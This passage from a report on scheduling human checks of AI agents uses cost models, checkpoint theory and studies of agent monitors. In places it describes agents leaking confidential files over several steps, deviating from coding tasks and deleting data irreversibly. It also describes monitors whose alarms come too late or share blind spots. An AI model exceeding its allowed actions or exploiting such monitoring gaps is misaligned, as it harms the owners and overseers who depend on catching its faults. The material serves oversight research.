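These probabilities likely overstate the danger. The labels depended on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an e-mail could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the confidential parts. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from a model in which risk accumulates and a violation is permanent. In their runs, which lasted at most 25 steps, about half the agents committed a violation.

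A monitor may detect most deviations but raise its alarms at the wrong time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding agents that departed from their task at a known step. It counted an alarm as early enough if it came at that step or within the next three. A monitor with 847 fixed patterns raised an alarm in 86% of the harmful runs, but only 23% of those alarms came early enough, about the share expected from random timing. So it gave a timely alarm in about 20% of all harmful runs.

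More than three quarters of one monitor's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Stopping the agent at each of these alarms would have prevented the harm, but only by halting work that was still harmless. Premature alarms can also make an average delay look good. If a monitor gives half its alarms five steps early and half five steps late, its average delay is zero. Another monitor reached 89% on the same timing measure, but no method combined timely alarms with a high detection rate and few false alarms. Language models wrote the records, using 127 patterns from real incidents and security catalogues, so the results are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting success rates in a company.

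All the formulas so far also assume that an intervention works. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a program returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% in a control that only resampled, but more than half the failures still remained.

### What clean checks prove

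Suppose the owner has checked 300 steps and found nothing wrong. If her checks are perfect and each step goes wrong independently with the same probability x, the chance of 300 clean checks is (1 − x)^300. This falls to 5% when x is about 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one finding more than 95% of the time, so her 95% upper bound on the deviation rate is about 1%.

The owner can estimate the bound by dividing three by the number of checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise consider a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. It credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If the checks are imperfect, the owner must also divide by q, so a q of 0.8 raises her bound to about 1.25%.

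Even if an agent deviates in only 1% of its steps, a 200-step migration has an 87% chance of including at least one deviation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) makes the same point about models that pass a small test and then answer billions of requests. If request i leads to the unwanted behaviour with probability p_i, the chance that it occurs at least once is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). If an agent goes wrong in one step out of 10,000, the owner has a 97% chance of seeing 300 clean checks, but a firm that runs 500 such migrations a year should expect ten deviations.

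When a test finds no instance of a behaviour, Jones and colleagues try to learn more from it by estimating how likely each request is to produce that behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests to a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to warn of danger but not to certify that an agent is safe, and the method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test.

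The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who base decisions on the bound to be cautious may decide badly, and that they should use what they already know. Suppose the owner's records show ten deviations in 5,000 comparable steps, a rate of 0.2%. Adding 300 clean checks lowers her estimate only to 0.19%. If she planned with the 1% upper bound instead, she would expect two deviations per migration rather than the 0.4 her records suggest, and might spend time on checks that would be more useful on another task.

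The owner must also count the checks that found a problem. A reader of *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) asks whether someone who finds an error on the first page and none on the next 300 can analyse those 300 separately. Dropping the first page because it contained the error would make the text look better than it is. With one finding in 301 checks, the upper bound is about 1.6%. The owner may start a new count if she has removed the cause of the first error, since she is then checking a different process.

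### When deviations cluster or checks share a blind spot

Three hundred checks may provide far less information than 300 independent observations. The agent's list of matching fields affects every business customer in a migration, so their invoice addresses are either all right or all wrong. If the owner opens 30 of these customers' records in each of ten migrations and finds no errors, she has only ten independent observations of the list. Her upper bound on the share of migrations with a faulty list is therefore 26%.

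Clustering also matters within a single migration if she always reads consecutive steps. Suppose she reads one block of five steps in every 20, and five steps contain a visible fault. She has a 76% chance of reading at least one faulty step if they are far apart, but only a 45% chance if they are consecutive. If she instead decides separately whether to read each step, with a one in four chance of reading it, her chance of reading at least one faulty step is 76% in both cases.

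More checks don't help if the owner misses the same thing every time. The figure of 99.2% for three checks is right only if misses are independent. Suppose instead that q is 0.8 because she always recognises four kinds of deviation out of five and never the fifth. Her chance of catching a deviation is then 80% whether she checks once, three times or 300 times. Her 300 clean checks put a bound of 1% on the four kinds she can recognise, but no bound on the fifth.

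Safeguards can share a weakness too. PocketOS gave its agent its own safety rules on top of the safeguards in the programming tool Cursor, and its founder says both "failed simultaneously". If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, both will fail one time in 100 if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same cause defeats both.

The cases in *SafetyDrift* show that checking one step at a time can miss harm that arises from several steps together. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and e-mails it to someone outside the company. Each step may look acceptable by itself, so an overseer who judges them separately may approve all three. When Dhodapkar and Pishori had a language model judge each step without any memory of the earlier ones, it detected 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Also showing it the three latest actions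 raised detection only to 57.9%, and false alarms to 47.1%. To recognise such a leak when she checks the e-mail, the owner has to know which files the agent opened earlier.

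## How often should one check?

The owner can shorten her detection delay by checking more often, but each check takes time from other work. With a simple model of this tradeoff, she can find the best interval between checks and estimate how much she loses by choosing a different one.

### The cost model

Let c be the cost of one check, λ (lambda) the number of deviations per hour, and d the damage for each hour that a deviation goes undetected. An owner who checks every T hours pays c/T an hour for her checks. If they always succeed, a deviation lasts T/2 on average before she finds it, so deviations cost her λdT/2 an hour. The total hourly cost is about

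c/T + λdT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose a check takes five minutes of an employee's time at $24 an hour, so c is $2. The agent deviates once in 100 hours of work, so λ is 0.01. A deviation makes the billing program send one wrong invoice a minute, and each costs just under $7 to correct, so d is about $400 an hour. The best interval is then one hour, and the company pays $4 an hour, half for checks and half for damage.

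| Interval | Checks, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $8.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| 30 minutes | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 hour | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 hours | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 4 hours | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

The formula works when deviations are rare enough that a second one seldom begins before the owner has found the first. At very long intervals, it overestimates the damage. With 300 hours between checks, it gives $600 an hour, although the billing program can send at most $400 worth of wrong invoices an hour.

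The best interval may also be at least as long as the task. If the agent deviated only once in 10,000 hours, the formula would give ten hours, the length of the whole migration. The owner could then leave the agent alone until the end, provided it did nothing irreversible before then.

### A flat optimum

Checking twice or half as often as is best raises the cost from $4 to $5. An interval k times the best one multiplies the cost by (k + 1/k)/2, so an interval 20% too long adds less than 2%, and one three times as long as the best adds 67%. When the interval is only slightly too long, the owner's savings on checks almost make up for the extra damage. So she can wait another ten minutes for the agent to finish a batch, when its work is easier to judge, with little added cost.

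Irregular checks cost more than regular ones. If the owner checks at random moments, once an hour on average, the mean delay is a full hour instead of half an hour, because a deviation is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one. Her best average interval becomes 42 minutes, and the total cost rises by $1.66 to $5.66. The extra cost is worth paying only if she believes the agent behaves better when it can't predict her checks.

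### Cheaper checks and slow responses

Suppose a program takes over the checks at two cents each, a hundredth of the old price. The best interval falls to six minutes, a tenth of what it was, because it is proportional to the square root of c. The owner then checks 10 times as often, though the same money would buy 100 times as many checks.

Checking 100 times as often, every 36 seconds, would cost her $2 an hour and reduce the damage to two cents. Checking every six minutes costs 20 cents an hour and leaves 20 cents of damage. The 90 extra checks an hour would therefore cost $1.80 and prevent only 18 cents of damage. Staying with hourly checks would be just as wasteful as checking every 36 seconds, since she would pay two cents for checks and lose $2 to damage.

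The same square root applies to the other quantities. If the damage per hour is four times as high, or the agent deviates four times as often, she should check twice as often.

The hourly cost so far leaves out the damage that continues during the response time r, which adds λdr. With a response time of 15 minutes, this comes to $1 an hour. The amount doesn't depend on how often she checks, so it doesn't affect the best interval.

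It does affect where she should spend her money. The response accounts for $1 of the $5 hourly cost when an employee checks every hour, and $1 of $1.40 when a program does the checking. With the program, cutting the response time from 15 minutes to five would save 67 cents an hour, more than she would save if the checks were free and instantaneous.

### Checks that miss

If each check finds a deviation only with probability q, the mean delay is T(1/q − 1/2) instead of T/2, and the best interval becomes

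T* = √(c/(λd(1/q − 1/2)))

With q at 0.8, the best interval falls from 60 minutes to 49, and the hourly cost rises to $4.90. An owner who kept checking every hour would pay $5 an hour. With q at 0.5, the best interval is 35 minutes and the hourly cost is $6.93.

She can use the formula to choose between careful and hasty checks, because the lowest possible cost depends on the product c(1/q − 1/2). The product is 1.5 for both a careful $2 check that finds 80% of faults and a hasty $1 check that finds 50%. The two are equally good, as long as she makes the careful checks every 49 minutes and the hasty ones every 24.

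All this assumes that misses are independent. If q is 0.8 because she never recognises a kind of deviation that makes up a fifth of the total, she should leave that kind out when she sets the interval. That leaves 0.8 deviations per 100 hours, and the best interval is 67 minutes. She should therefore check slightly less often than every hour, not more often as she would for random misses, and spend the money saved on a different kind of check.

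The cost of a check, c, includes the average cost of false alarms. If one check in 20 raises a false alarm that costs $20 in lost work, false alarms add an average of $1 per check, bringing c to $3.

### Where the square root comes from

Factory engineers have calculated inspection intervals from costs since the 1950s. The square-root rule is best known from computing, where the question was how often to save a long job. If a job failed, the computer centre had to restart it from the last saved copy, called a checkpoint, and repeat the work done since. John W. Young observed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) that centres chose the time between saves by rules of thumb that nobody had properly justified.

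Young assumed that failures strike at random at a constant average rate and that operators notice them at once. The time lost to a failure consists of all the saves made since the previous failure and the work done since the last save. He averaged this over all the moments at which a failure could strike and looked for the interval with the smallest average. If T_s is the time a save takes and T_f the mean time between failures, the result is approximately

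T² = 2T_sT_f − T_s²

Young dropped the last term because a save takes far less time than the interval between failures. The result is the owner's formula with c = T_s, λ = 1/T_f and d = 1, since each hour of lost work counts as one hour of loss.

His example was an IBM mainframe that ran 14.72 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its work. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes, and the term he dropped would have changed this by about a tenth of a second. At that interval, saving work and redoing lost work take up roughly 2.4% of the machine's time, compared with 3.8% if it saves once an hour.

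In Young's problem, a crash is noticed immediately and destroys the work done since the last save, whereas the owner's agent can use a wrong address unnoticed and cause damage until the next check. Both periods average half an interval, so the formulas agree. They differ if the owner cannot tell when the fault began and has to discard everything since her last clean check. She then loses a whole interval each time, and the best interval is shorter by a factor of √2.

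The owner also needs to decide which time to count for each check. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a short note that derives Young's rule in a simpler way, counts only the "exposed" time of a save, the part that holds up the job. On a large machine, a save may run in the background for several minutes but stop the job for only a few seconds, and only those seconds go into the formula. Similarly, if the agent keeps working while the owner reads, she should count only her own time. If the agent has to wait, she should add the value of its lost time.

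### Does the rule hold up on real failures?

Young's assumptions are doubtful even for computers. El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, tested the rule on logs of 23,600 failures, collected over nearly ten years from 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They simulated a job that used an entire system, varied the time each save took from 20 seconds to an hour, and recorded how much time the job wasted. Then they searched all fixed intervals between saves for the one that would have wasted the least time.

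The share of time wasted under Young's rule was in most cases within 2% of the lowest possible, even on systems whose failures were far from random. More elaborate methods did only negligibly better. Operators of large installations nevertheless told El-Sayed and Schroeder that many of them still saved "once every hour" because the published solutions seemed too complicated.

They also tested the rule with wrong failure rates. Using double or half the true rate raised the wasted time by only 5% to 10%. The cost model predicts 6%, since doubling the rate shortens the interval by a factor of only 1.4.

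The tests show that the square-root rule still works under bad assumptions about when failures happen. They are weaker evidence about detection, because nobody has to recognise the fault when a computer crashes. *Checkpointing à la Young/Daly*, a survey whose title refers to Young's formula and a later refinement of it, notes that the rule was designed for applications that can be interrupted at any moment and whose parts depend closely on one another. An agent in the middle of a batch is harder to interrupt. Young called the interval a design goal that a computer centre would not always meet exactly if it could save only between steps of different lengths.

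### Different intervals for different checks

An owner may need more than one kind of check. Suppose checking the invoices for wrong addresses costs $2, and checking who can open which folder, to find leaks, costs $8. Both problems do $400 of damage an hour, but leaks happen only once in 1,000 hours. If she always did both checks together, the best interval would be about two hours, at a total cost of $9.38 an hour. If she schedules them separately, she checks the invoices every hour and the folders about every six hours, and the total cost falls to $6.53 an hour.

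Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing*, found the corresponding result for computers that save copies at several levels to protect against different kinds of error. To a first approximation, the lowest total overhead is the sum of √(2λC) over the levels, where C is the time a save takes at that level and λ is the rate of the errors it protects against. They also calculated which levels to use, since an extra level can add more overhead than it removes.

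### The value of the next look

Many supervisors sample to make adjustments as well as to find faults, and they learn from a sample even when nothing is wrong. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for this case. The supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available, and chooses the time until the next sample that maximises a given payoff.

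The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a statistical method for calculating the value of information before collecting it. The supervisor lists what a sample might reveal, decides what to do in each case, and averages the resulting payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The sample's value is this average minus the payoff from carrying on without it. A sample is worth nothing if no result would change the supervisor's decision.

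Suppose the owner can set how fast the agent copies records, and the right speed depends on how busy the web shop is. Her setting is right just after she checks the shop's load, but it fits less well as the load drifts, so another check becomes more valuable. If the load drifts like a random walk, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the time since her last check. If the loss is proportional to that squared error, the sum has the same form as before, with the speed of the drift in place of λd, and the best interval is again a square root.

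But a shop's load usually returns to a normal level. After a few hours, her old reading is no better a guide to the current load than the long-run average, and waiting longer doesn't make her setting any worse. If looking takes enough effort, she should stop looking and set the speed for an average day.

The same reasoning explains the one-hour interval for faults. An hour after a clean check, there is about a 1% chance that the agent has gone wrong, so waiting another hour would cost $400 × 1%, or $4 an hour, which equals the average hourly cost of the whole arrangement. Waiting costs less than that average before the hour is up and more afterward. If something has made her suspicious enough to put the chance at 10%, she is far past the point where she should check.

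### People who look too soon

In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse tested how well people make this choice. Participants followed the wandering signal, choosing how far ahead to predict before sampling again and what value to predict. The penalty for a wrong prediction grew with the square of the error.

Participants were consistently reluctant to choose long prediction intervals, even when the best strategy required them. They paid for samples that provided too little information to justify the price.

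Sheridan and Rouse also asked which values of the task's parameters would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal. They used the gap between those values and the real ones to measure how far the person had departed from the best strategy. We can do the same with the owner. If she looks every half hour when every hour would be best, she is behaving as if the agent deviated four times as often as it does, or as if each hour of damage cost $1,600. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which of the two she believes, or whether she just feels uneasy when she isn't looking.

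Checking at half the best interval raises a supervisor's total loss by only 25%, but checking at a quarter of it more than doubles the loss. It is uncertain whether supervisors of AI agents also tend to check too often. The participants' task was to sample a single signal, whereas a supervisor with a full day of other work may well check too rarely.

### When the deviation rate is unknown

An owner seldom knows λ. El-Sayed and Schroeder estimated the failure rate from a moving average of recent failures, and a window of 30 days or more worked well for every system. But their four largest systems failed at least once a day on average, while an agent that deviates once in 100 hours would deviate only a handful of times in several months of office hours.

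A handful of recorded deviations is almost enough. With four, the estimated rate will typically be off by about 50%. If the estimate is 50% too low, the owner's total loss is 6% higher than necessary, and if it is 50% too high, 2% higher.

Choosing an interval is harder if she has found no deviations. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 1% of steps, or 0.2 deviations an hour at 20 steps an hour, and the formula gives an interval of 13 minutes. If she uses older records with a rate of 0.2% of steps, it gives 30 minutes. If the records are right, checking every 13 minutes costs $10.73 an hour instead of $8, about a third more. The extra may be worth paying during the first week with a new agent, but not for a whole year.

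A larger danger is that she estimates the rate only from deviations she has found. If her checks never reveal leaked files, her estimated leak rate will be zero, and the formula will give a checking rate of zero for leaks. The rate can also change overnight when the provider replaces the model behind the agent.

### When deviations come together

Young warned that failures tend to cluster in practice, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". El-Sayed and Schroeder report that on some of the Los Alamos systems, a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week.

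Clustering affects the formula less than one might expect. Even when deviations arrive in groups, the average damage is still the number of deviations multiplied by the damage each one does, as long as their damage simply adds up. But with a fixed interval, the owner can't respond to a fault by checking again sooner.

Correlation matters more when many agents can fail together. Suppose 50 agents each deviate once in 100 hours and each deviation costs $400 an hour. If they fail independently, she has to check every agent every hour, and pays $200 an hour in all. If they instead fail only together, because they share a faulty instruction, each agent's average rate is unchanged, but a single event costs $20,000 an hour. If she checks all 50 in one round every hour, the event lasts half an hour and costs $10,000 on average.

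She could spread the same 50 checks evenly, one every 72 seconds. The next check would then reveal the shared fault, after 36 seconds on average, and the damage would be $200. If she were certain that the agents could only fail together, one check every eight or nine minutes would be enough, for a total of $28 an hour. She would need good grounds for that certainty, because this schedule would leave each agent unchecked for about seven hours at a time.

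### When the harm is final

The square root comes from damage that builds up hour by hour. With unrecoverable harm, the owner loses nothing until the time to damage W has passed, and then she loses everything at once. Let D be the size of that loss and λ the rate of the deviations that lead to it. If her checks are perfect and the interval is at least W − r, she catches a share (W − r)/T of them in time, and her hourly cost is

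c/T + λD(1 − (W − r)/T)

The cost is lowest either when she checks at intervals of W − r or when she doesn't check at all. If λD(W − r) is greater than c, checking more often lowers the total cost until the interval reaches W − r. At that interval she catches everything, so further checks only add to the cost. If λD(W − r) is less than c, the average cost is lowest with no checks.

A deviation that happens once in 10,000 hours and destroys $100,000 worth of data causes an average loss of $10 an hour without checks. If the data are destroyed after 20 minutes and responding takes five, a check must come within the first 15 minutes to prevent the loss. At $2 a check, hourly checks reduce the combined cost of checks and losses only to $9.50 an hour, while checks every 15 minutes reduce it to $8. If the data are worth only $50,000, the average loss without checks is $5 an hour, less than the $8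 cost of checking every 15 minutes, so by this reckoning the person delegating should accept the risk.

A large firm might reasonably accept that. A small company whose agent works 2,000 hours a year would expect the loss once in five years, and if the loss would ruin it, it can't rely on the average cost to set the interval. It has to choose an interval that fits within W − r. In the migration, where W is 120 minutes and r is 15, perfect checks would have to come at least every 105 minutes. If each check has only a 0.8 chance (q) of catching the problem and misses are independent, the owner needs three checks within the 105 minutes to have a 99% chance of catching it, which means checking every 35 minutes.

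Since W varies, she should plan for the shortest value she considers realistic, not the average. When W is shorter than r, as with a deletion that takes nine seconds, no checking interval is short enough, and she has to require approval before the action or add a delay after it.

### Trust measured by the cost of checking

People often explain how closely they watch someone by how much they trust them. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) uses this link to measure trust. In its theory, trust is a property of relying on a person or artificial agent for a goal, and it decreases as the delegator plans to use more resources for monitoring. Only resources planned at the outset count, including those planned for stepping in.

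The measure compares planned spending on monitoring, m, with the stakes, pG − (1 − p)L, where p is the delegator's confidence that the agent will succeed, G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. Confidence p depends on m because monitoring makes success more likely. Under the measure's first axiom, trust falls as planned monitoring increases if the agent's perceived reliability is fixed. Under the second, trust rises with the stakes if monitoring, G and L are fixed, in which case the stakes can be higher only because the delegator thinks the agent is more reliable.

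Loi and colleagues use these axioms and an assumption about how quickly trust declines to derive a scale on which 1 means full trust and no monitoring. Their example is Claire, a chief executive who would gain $150,000 if her team completed a project and lose $100,000 if it failed. She is 60% confident of success without monitoring and 86% confident if she spends $65,000 on it. Her stakes are then $115,000, and her trust is 0.55.

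In the cost model, Claire's stakes would be $50,000 without monitoring. Spending $65,000 on monitoring raises them by $65,000, so she is left with $50,000 either way. Judged by average returns, she has no reason to prefer either plan, yet her trust is 1 without monitoring and 0.55 with it. The average returns are equal because the example assumes that each dollar of monitoring adds the same amount of confidence until success is certain. In the owner's case returns diminish, which is why she has a best interval between checks. Loi and colleagues also offer a version in which confidence approaches certainty without reaching it, which is closer to the owner's case.

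Their measure passes one test against the cost model. If the owner comes to believe that her agent deviates a quarter as often as before, her best interval between checks doubles and her spending on checks over a ten-hour migration falls from $20 to $10. The measure correctly treats this drop in spending as a sign of more trust, but it responds weakly, since a fourfold improvement in the agent's expected reliability only halves her spending.

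The owner's spending on checks can also change while her opinion of the agent stays the same. When checks become 100 times cheaper, she looks ten times as often and spends a tenth as much. When the damage per hour quadruples, she spends twice as much. Loi and colleagues account for this by treating the price of monitoring, the possible gain and the possible loss as part of the context, and they accept comparisons of trust only within the same context. Without that condition, their theory would imply that the owner trusts the agent more whenever checks get cheaper. The condition also means that the falling cost of monitoring AI agents over several years can't show whether trust in them has changed.

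The measure works least well when monitoring is pointless. Loi and colleagues describe a worker who forgets or ignores every correction, so supervising him achieves almost nothing. His employer gives him simple tasks and leaves him alone precisely because he is not very trustworthy. If he became more conscientious, supervising him more would make sense. The same problem arises in the cost model when an owner's response time exceeds the time to damage. She gains nothing from checking, so she would plan no checks, and the scale would show full trust as long as she expected to gain from the task on average.

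Loi and colleagues accept that trust, in their sense, can be high even when the delegator doesn't consider the agent very trustworthy. Their number for trust therefore describes how she intends to act. She cannot use it to decide how often to check, which depends on the deviation rate, the damage a deviation does and the resources a check uses. If she wants to check less because she has come to trust the agent, she should be able to say how much lower she now thinks its deviation rate is.

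## Which steps should be checked, and should the rate change during the task?

The square-root rule gives the owner a single interval for the whole migration because it treats every hour of the agent's work alike. But the steps carry different risks. A mistake in matching the fields can spoil thousands of records, while copying is routine and deletion can't be undone. The owner can plan her checks around these differences before the agent starts, and change the interval as she learns how the run is going.

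### A schedule fixed in advance

Zhou and colleagues based their model of when to check on a routine they had observed in their eight participants. The participants confirmed whether the agent's current state was correct and, if it was wrong, searched forward from the last state they knew to be good until they reached the first error. They then told the agent how to correct that step, and the agent redid that step and every step after it. The researchers call this the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo cycle. Users who seldom check spend little time confirming, but each error takes longer to find and wastes more of the agent's work. The researchers use the model to look for the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

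Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let E(i, j) be the expected time from there to the end of the task, and let V(i) be the lowest value of E(i, j) for any choice of j. Then

E(i, j) = confirmation + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis of steps i + 1 to m + correction of m + redoing of steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over steps m = i + 1 to j. If all these steps are right, the user continues from j. If the first error is at m, she has verified the work only up to m − 1 and continues from there. The probabilities follow from the agent's chance of getting each step right. For example, the chance of no error is the product of these chances over all the steps.

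The user always checks after the last step, so the model works backwards from there. Correction time doesn't affect the comparison between schedules, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a task of five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does each step that the user diagnoses or the agent redoes. Suppose first that only step 5 is left to check. The check takes one unit. In 15% of cases the step is wrong, so diagnosing and redoing it take two more units, and the user must then check it again. The expected time is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which gives 1.53 units.

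If steps 4 and 5 remain, the user can check after each of them, which takes 3.06 units on average, or only after step 5, which takes 2.39, so the single check is better. Repeating this comparison for every earlier starting point gives the whole schedule.

| Last verified step | Best next check | Expected time from there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
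| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The user should therefore check after steps 2 and 5. This takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 if she checks after every step and 9.7 if she checks only at the end. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the five steps, which takes the same time under every schedule. The schedule can change during the task. If the check after step 2 shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, she has verified only step 1, so her next check should come after step 3.

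In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got no more than 70% of steps right, and only a final check when it got 99% right. When four unreliable steps were placed in the middle of a more reliable task, the checks moved closer together around them. The checks moved further apart when confirming took longer. They also moved further apart when diagnosing or redoing a step became quicker, because finding an error late then did less harm.

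In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the number of checks mattered more than their exact position. They also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, running each 5,000 times, and their own schedule was only slightly faster than the random schedule with the best average number of checks. But every step in these simulated tasks was equally reliable, so choosing the position well could help only a little. It would help more in the migration, where matching the fields is riskier than copying another batch.

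### How people fared with the schedule

Forty-eight people from a university community then tried the model's schedule while supervising simulated agents on three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing a cooking game. The researchers had prepared the agents' steps and screenshots so that each run took a fixed time and went wrong at a step the researchers chose. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

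The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, the 13.54% saving mentioned earlier. The saving was largest for shopping, at 17%, and smallest for image editing, at 7%. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because participants had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

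Intermediate checks saved time mainly when the agent went wrong early in a task, cutting the total by about 29%, compared with 2% when it went wrong in the middle. They added 4.5% when the error came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the final check would have caught the error anyway. This supports checking the field list early in the migration, because an error there would force the agent to repeat the most work.

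The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the model's assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, depending on the task, about a third of runs would contain none. The experiment also had no group with evenly spaced checks, so it shows that checking along the way can beat checking at the end, but not that people do better with the model's schedule than with a check every four steps.

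Several of the model's assumptions are also generous. In the model, one error spoils every later state, so the agent never repairs its own mistakes, and the user recognises every error when she checks (q = 1), although participants in the earlier study missed some. The agent waits while she checks, so no damage occurs in the meantime. The model requires an accuracy figure for each step.

The model's main limitation is that it accounts only for time. A wrong flight booking may take two minutes to redo but still cost the user a rescheduling fee. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions should also account for money and risk, and should require a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent appears.

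Participants were unreliable judges of where to check. They wanted frequent checks for important or difficult tasks, such as planning a trip, and few for easy ones, such as filling a shopping cart. But shopping had the lowest accuracy per step, so under the model it needed frequent checks. Participants who had expected few checks were still frustrated when the agent got the shopping wrong.

### When a clean check justifies a longer wait

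One participant compared the agent to a new employee whose manager inspects intermediate work until the employee has done the job correctly several times. Zhou and colleagues suggest assuming at first that the agent's accuracy is low, then raising the estimate as its work proves correct, which would space the checks further apart. Their experiment did not test this.

The owner should wait longer after a clean check only if she learns something from it about how often the agent deviates. Suppose she already knows that the agent deviates on average once in 100 hours, whatever has happened before. The risk of a deviation after a clean check is then the same as it was after the previous one, so the next interval should be just as long.

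Suppose half of all runs are healthy, averaging one deviation per 1,000 steps, and half are troubled, averaging one per 20. At the start, the expected rate is about 2.6 deviations per 100 steps. Once she knows the first 60 steps were clean, the chance that this run is troubled falls from 50% to 5%, and the expected rate falls to 0.33 per 100 steps. By the square-root rule, her best interval between checks is then nearly three times as long.

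A single deviation at this point raises the chance of a troubled run from 5% to 71%, and the expected rate to 3.6 per 100 steps, which is higher than at the start. She should therefore go straight back to her original interval, or one slightly shorter. Good and troubled runs differ so much in this example that one deviation outweighs the 60 good steps. If they differed less, she would have reason to react more mildly.

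### Variable intervals in factories

Quality engineers worked out a schedule of this kind in the 1980s. A factory using an ordinary control chart takes samples at equal intervals, and the chart raises an alarm if a sample's average falls outside the control limits. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, let the interval depend on the last sample. If the average is close to its target, the factory waits longer than usual before the next sample. If it is near a control limit but still inside, the factory samples again soon. Reynolds and colleagues found this "substantially more efficient" than equal intervals.

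*A Variable Sampling Interval Synthetic Xbar Chart for the Process Mean* (Lee, Khoo and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for the simplest version, which has one short and one long interval. A pair of warning limits inside the control limits determines which interval applies. The average time until an alarm is the average number of samples multiplied by the average interval between them.

Suppose the factory sets its control limits three standard errors from the target and its warning limits one standard error from it. The factory waits 10 minutes after a sample that falls between the warning and control limits, and 83 minutes after a sample inside the warning limits. While the process is sound, the average interval is one hour, so the factory takes as many samples and raises as many false alarms as it would with hourly sampling.

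If a machine slips out of adjustment and the true average moves by two standard errors, it takes 6.3 samples on average under either schedule before one falls outside the control limits. That is 6.3 hours with hourly sampling. Under the variable schedule, most samples now fall in the warning zone, so the average interval shrinks to 24 minutes and the alarm comes after about two and a half hours.

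The advantage of variable intervals depends on warning signs. Amin and Miller (1993) write in *A robustness study of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* that theoretical studies found variable intervals faster "for all but very large process shifts". If a fault is so large that the next sample is sure to reveal it, the detection time is just the wait for that sample. This wait averages 30 minutes with hourly sampling but 40 minutes with the variable schedule, because a sudden fault will probably begin during one of the long intervals.

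An agent can fail gradually or suddenly. It may become confused over dozens of steps and keep retrying the same failed command, in which case an owner who shortens the interval between checks at the first odd sign will find out sooner. Or it may send a destructive command after an hour of flawless work. Variable intervals then make her a little slower to notice on average, because she will have lengthened the interval after the last few clean checks.

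Two interval lengths are enough in practice, according to the dissertation *Variable sampling interval control charts* (1987), and they keep the chart simple. Switching between them too often is a nuisance for the people who take the samples, so *The switching behaviour of X-bar charts with variable sampling intervals* proposes rules that considerably reduce the number of switches. An owner with other work to do would also benefit from a schedule that does not change after every check.

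### An adaptive schedule for agents

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, apply the idea to AI agents that fix faults in software. Their monitor is a second language model, which first looks at the agent's fifth step. It reads what the agent has done so far, together with the action the agent proposes but has not yet carried out, and it chooses between two responses:

- If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, the monitor lets the action go ahead and adds advice for the steps that follow. The next interval is two steps longer than the last, up to a maximum of 20.
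- If the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed action, gives corrective advice and has the agent try the step again. The interval returns to five steps.

In a run without serious trouble, the monitor checks steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45, 60, 77 and 96, and then every 20 steps. That makes 13 checks in the 200-step migration, compared with 40 at a fixed interval of five steps. The wrong invoice addresses appear in the database at the end of step 70. An owner following this schedule would next look at 11:51 and again at 12:48, and either check would leave her enough time to hold back the invoices.

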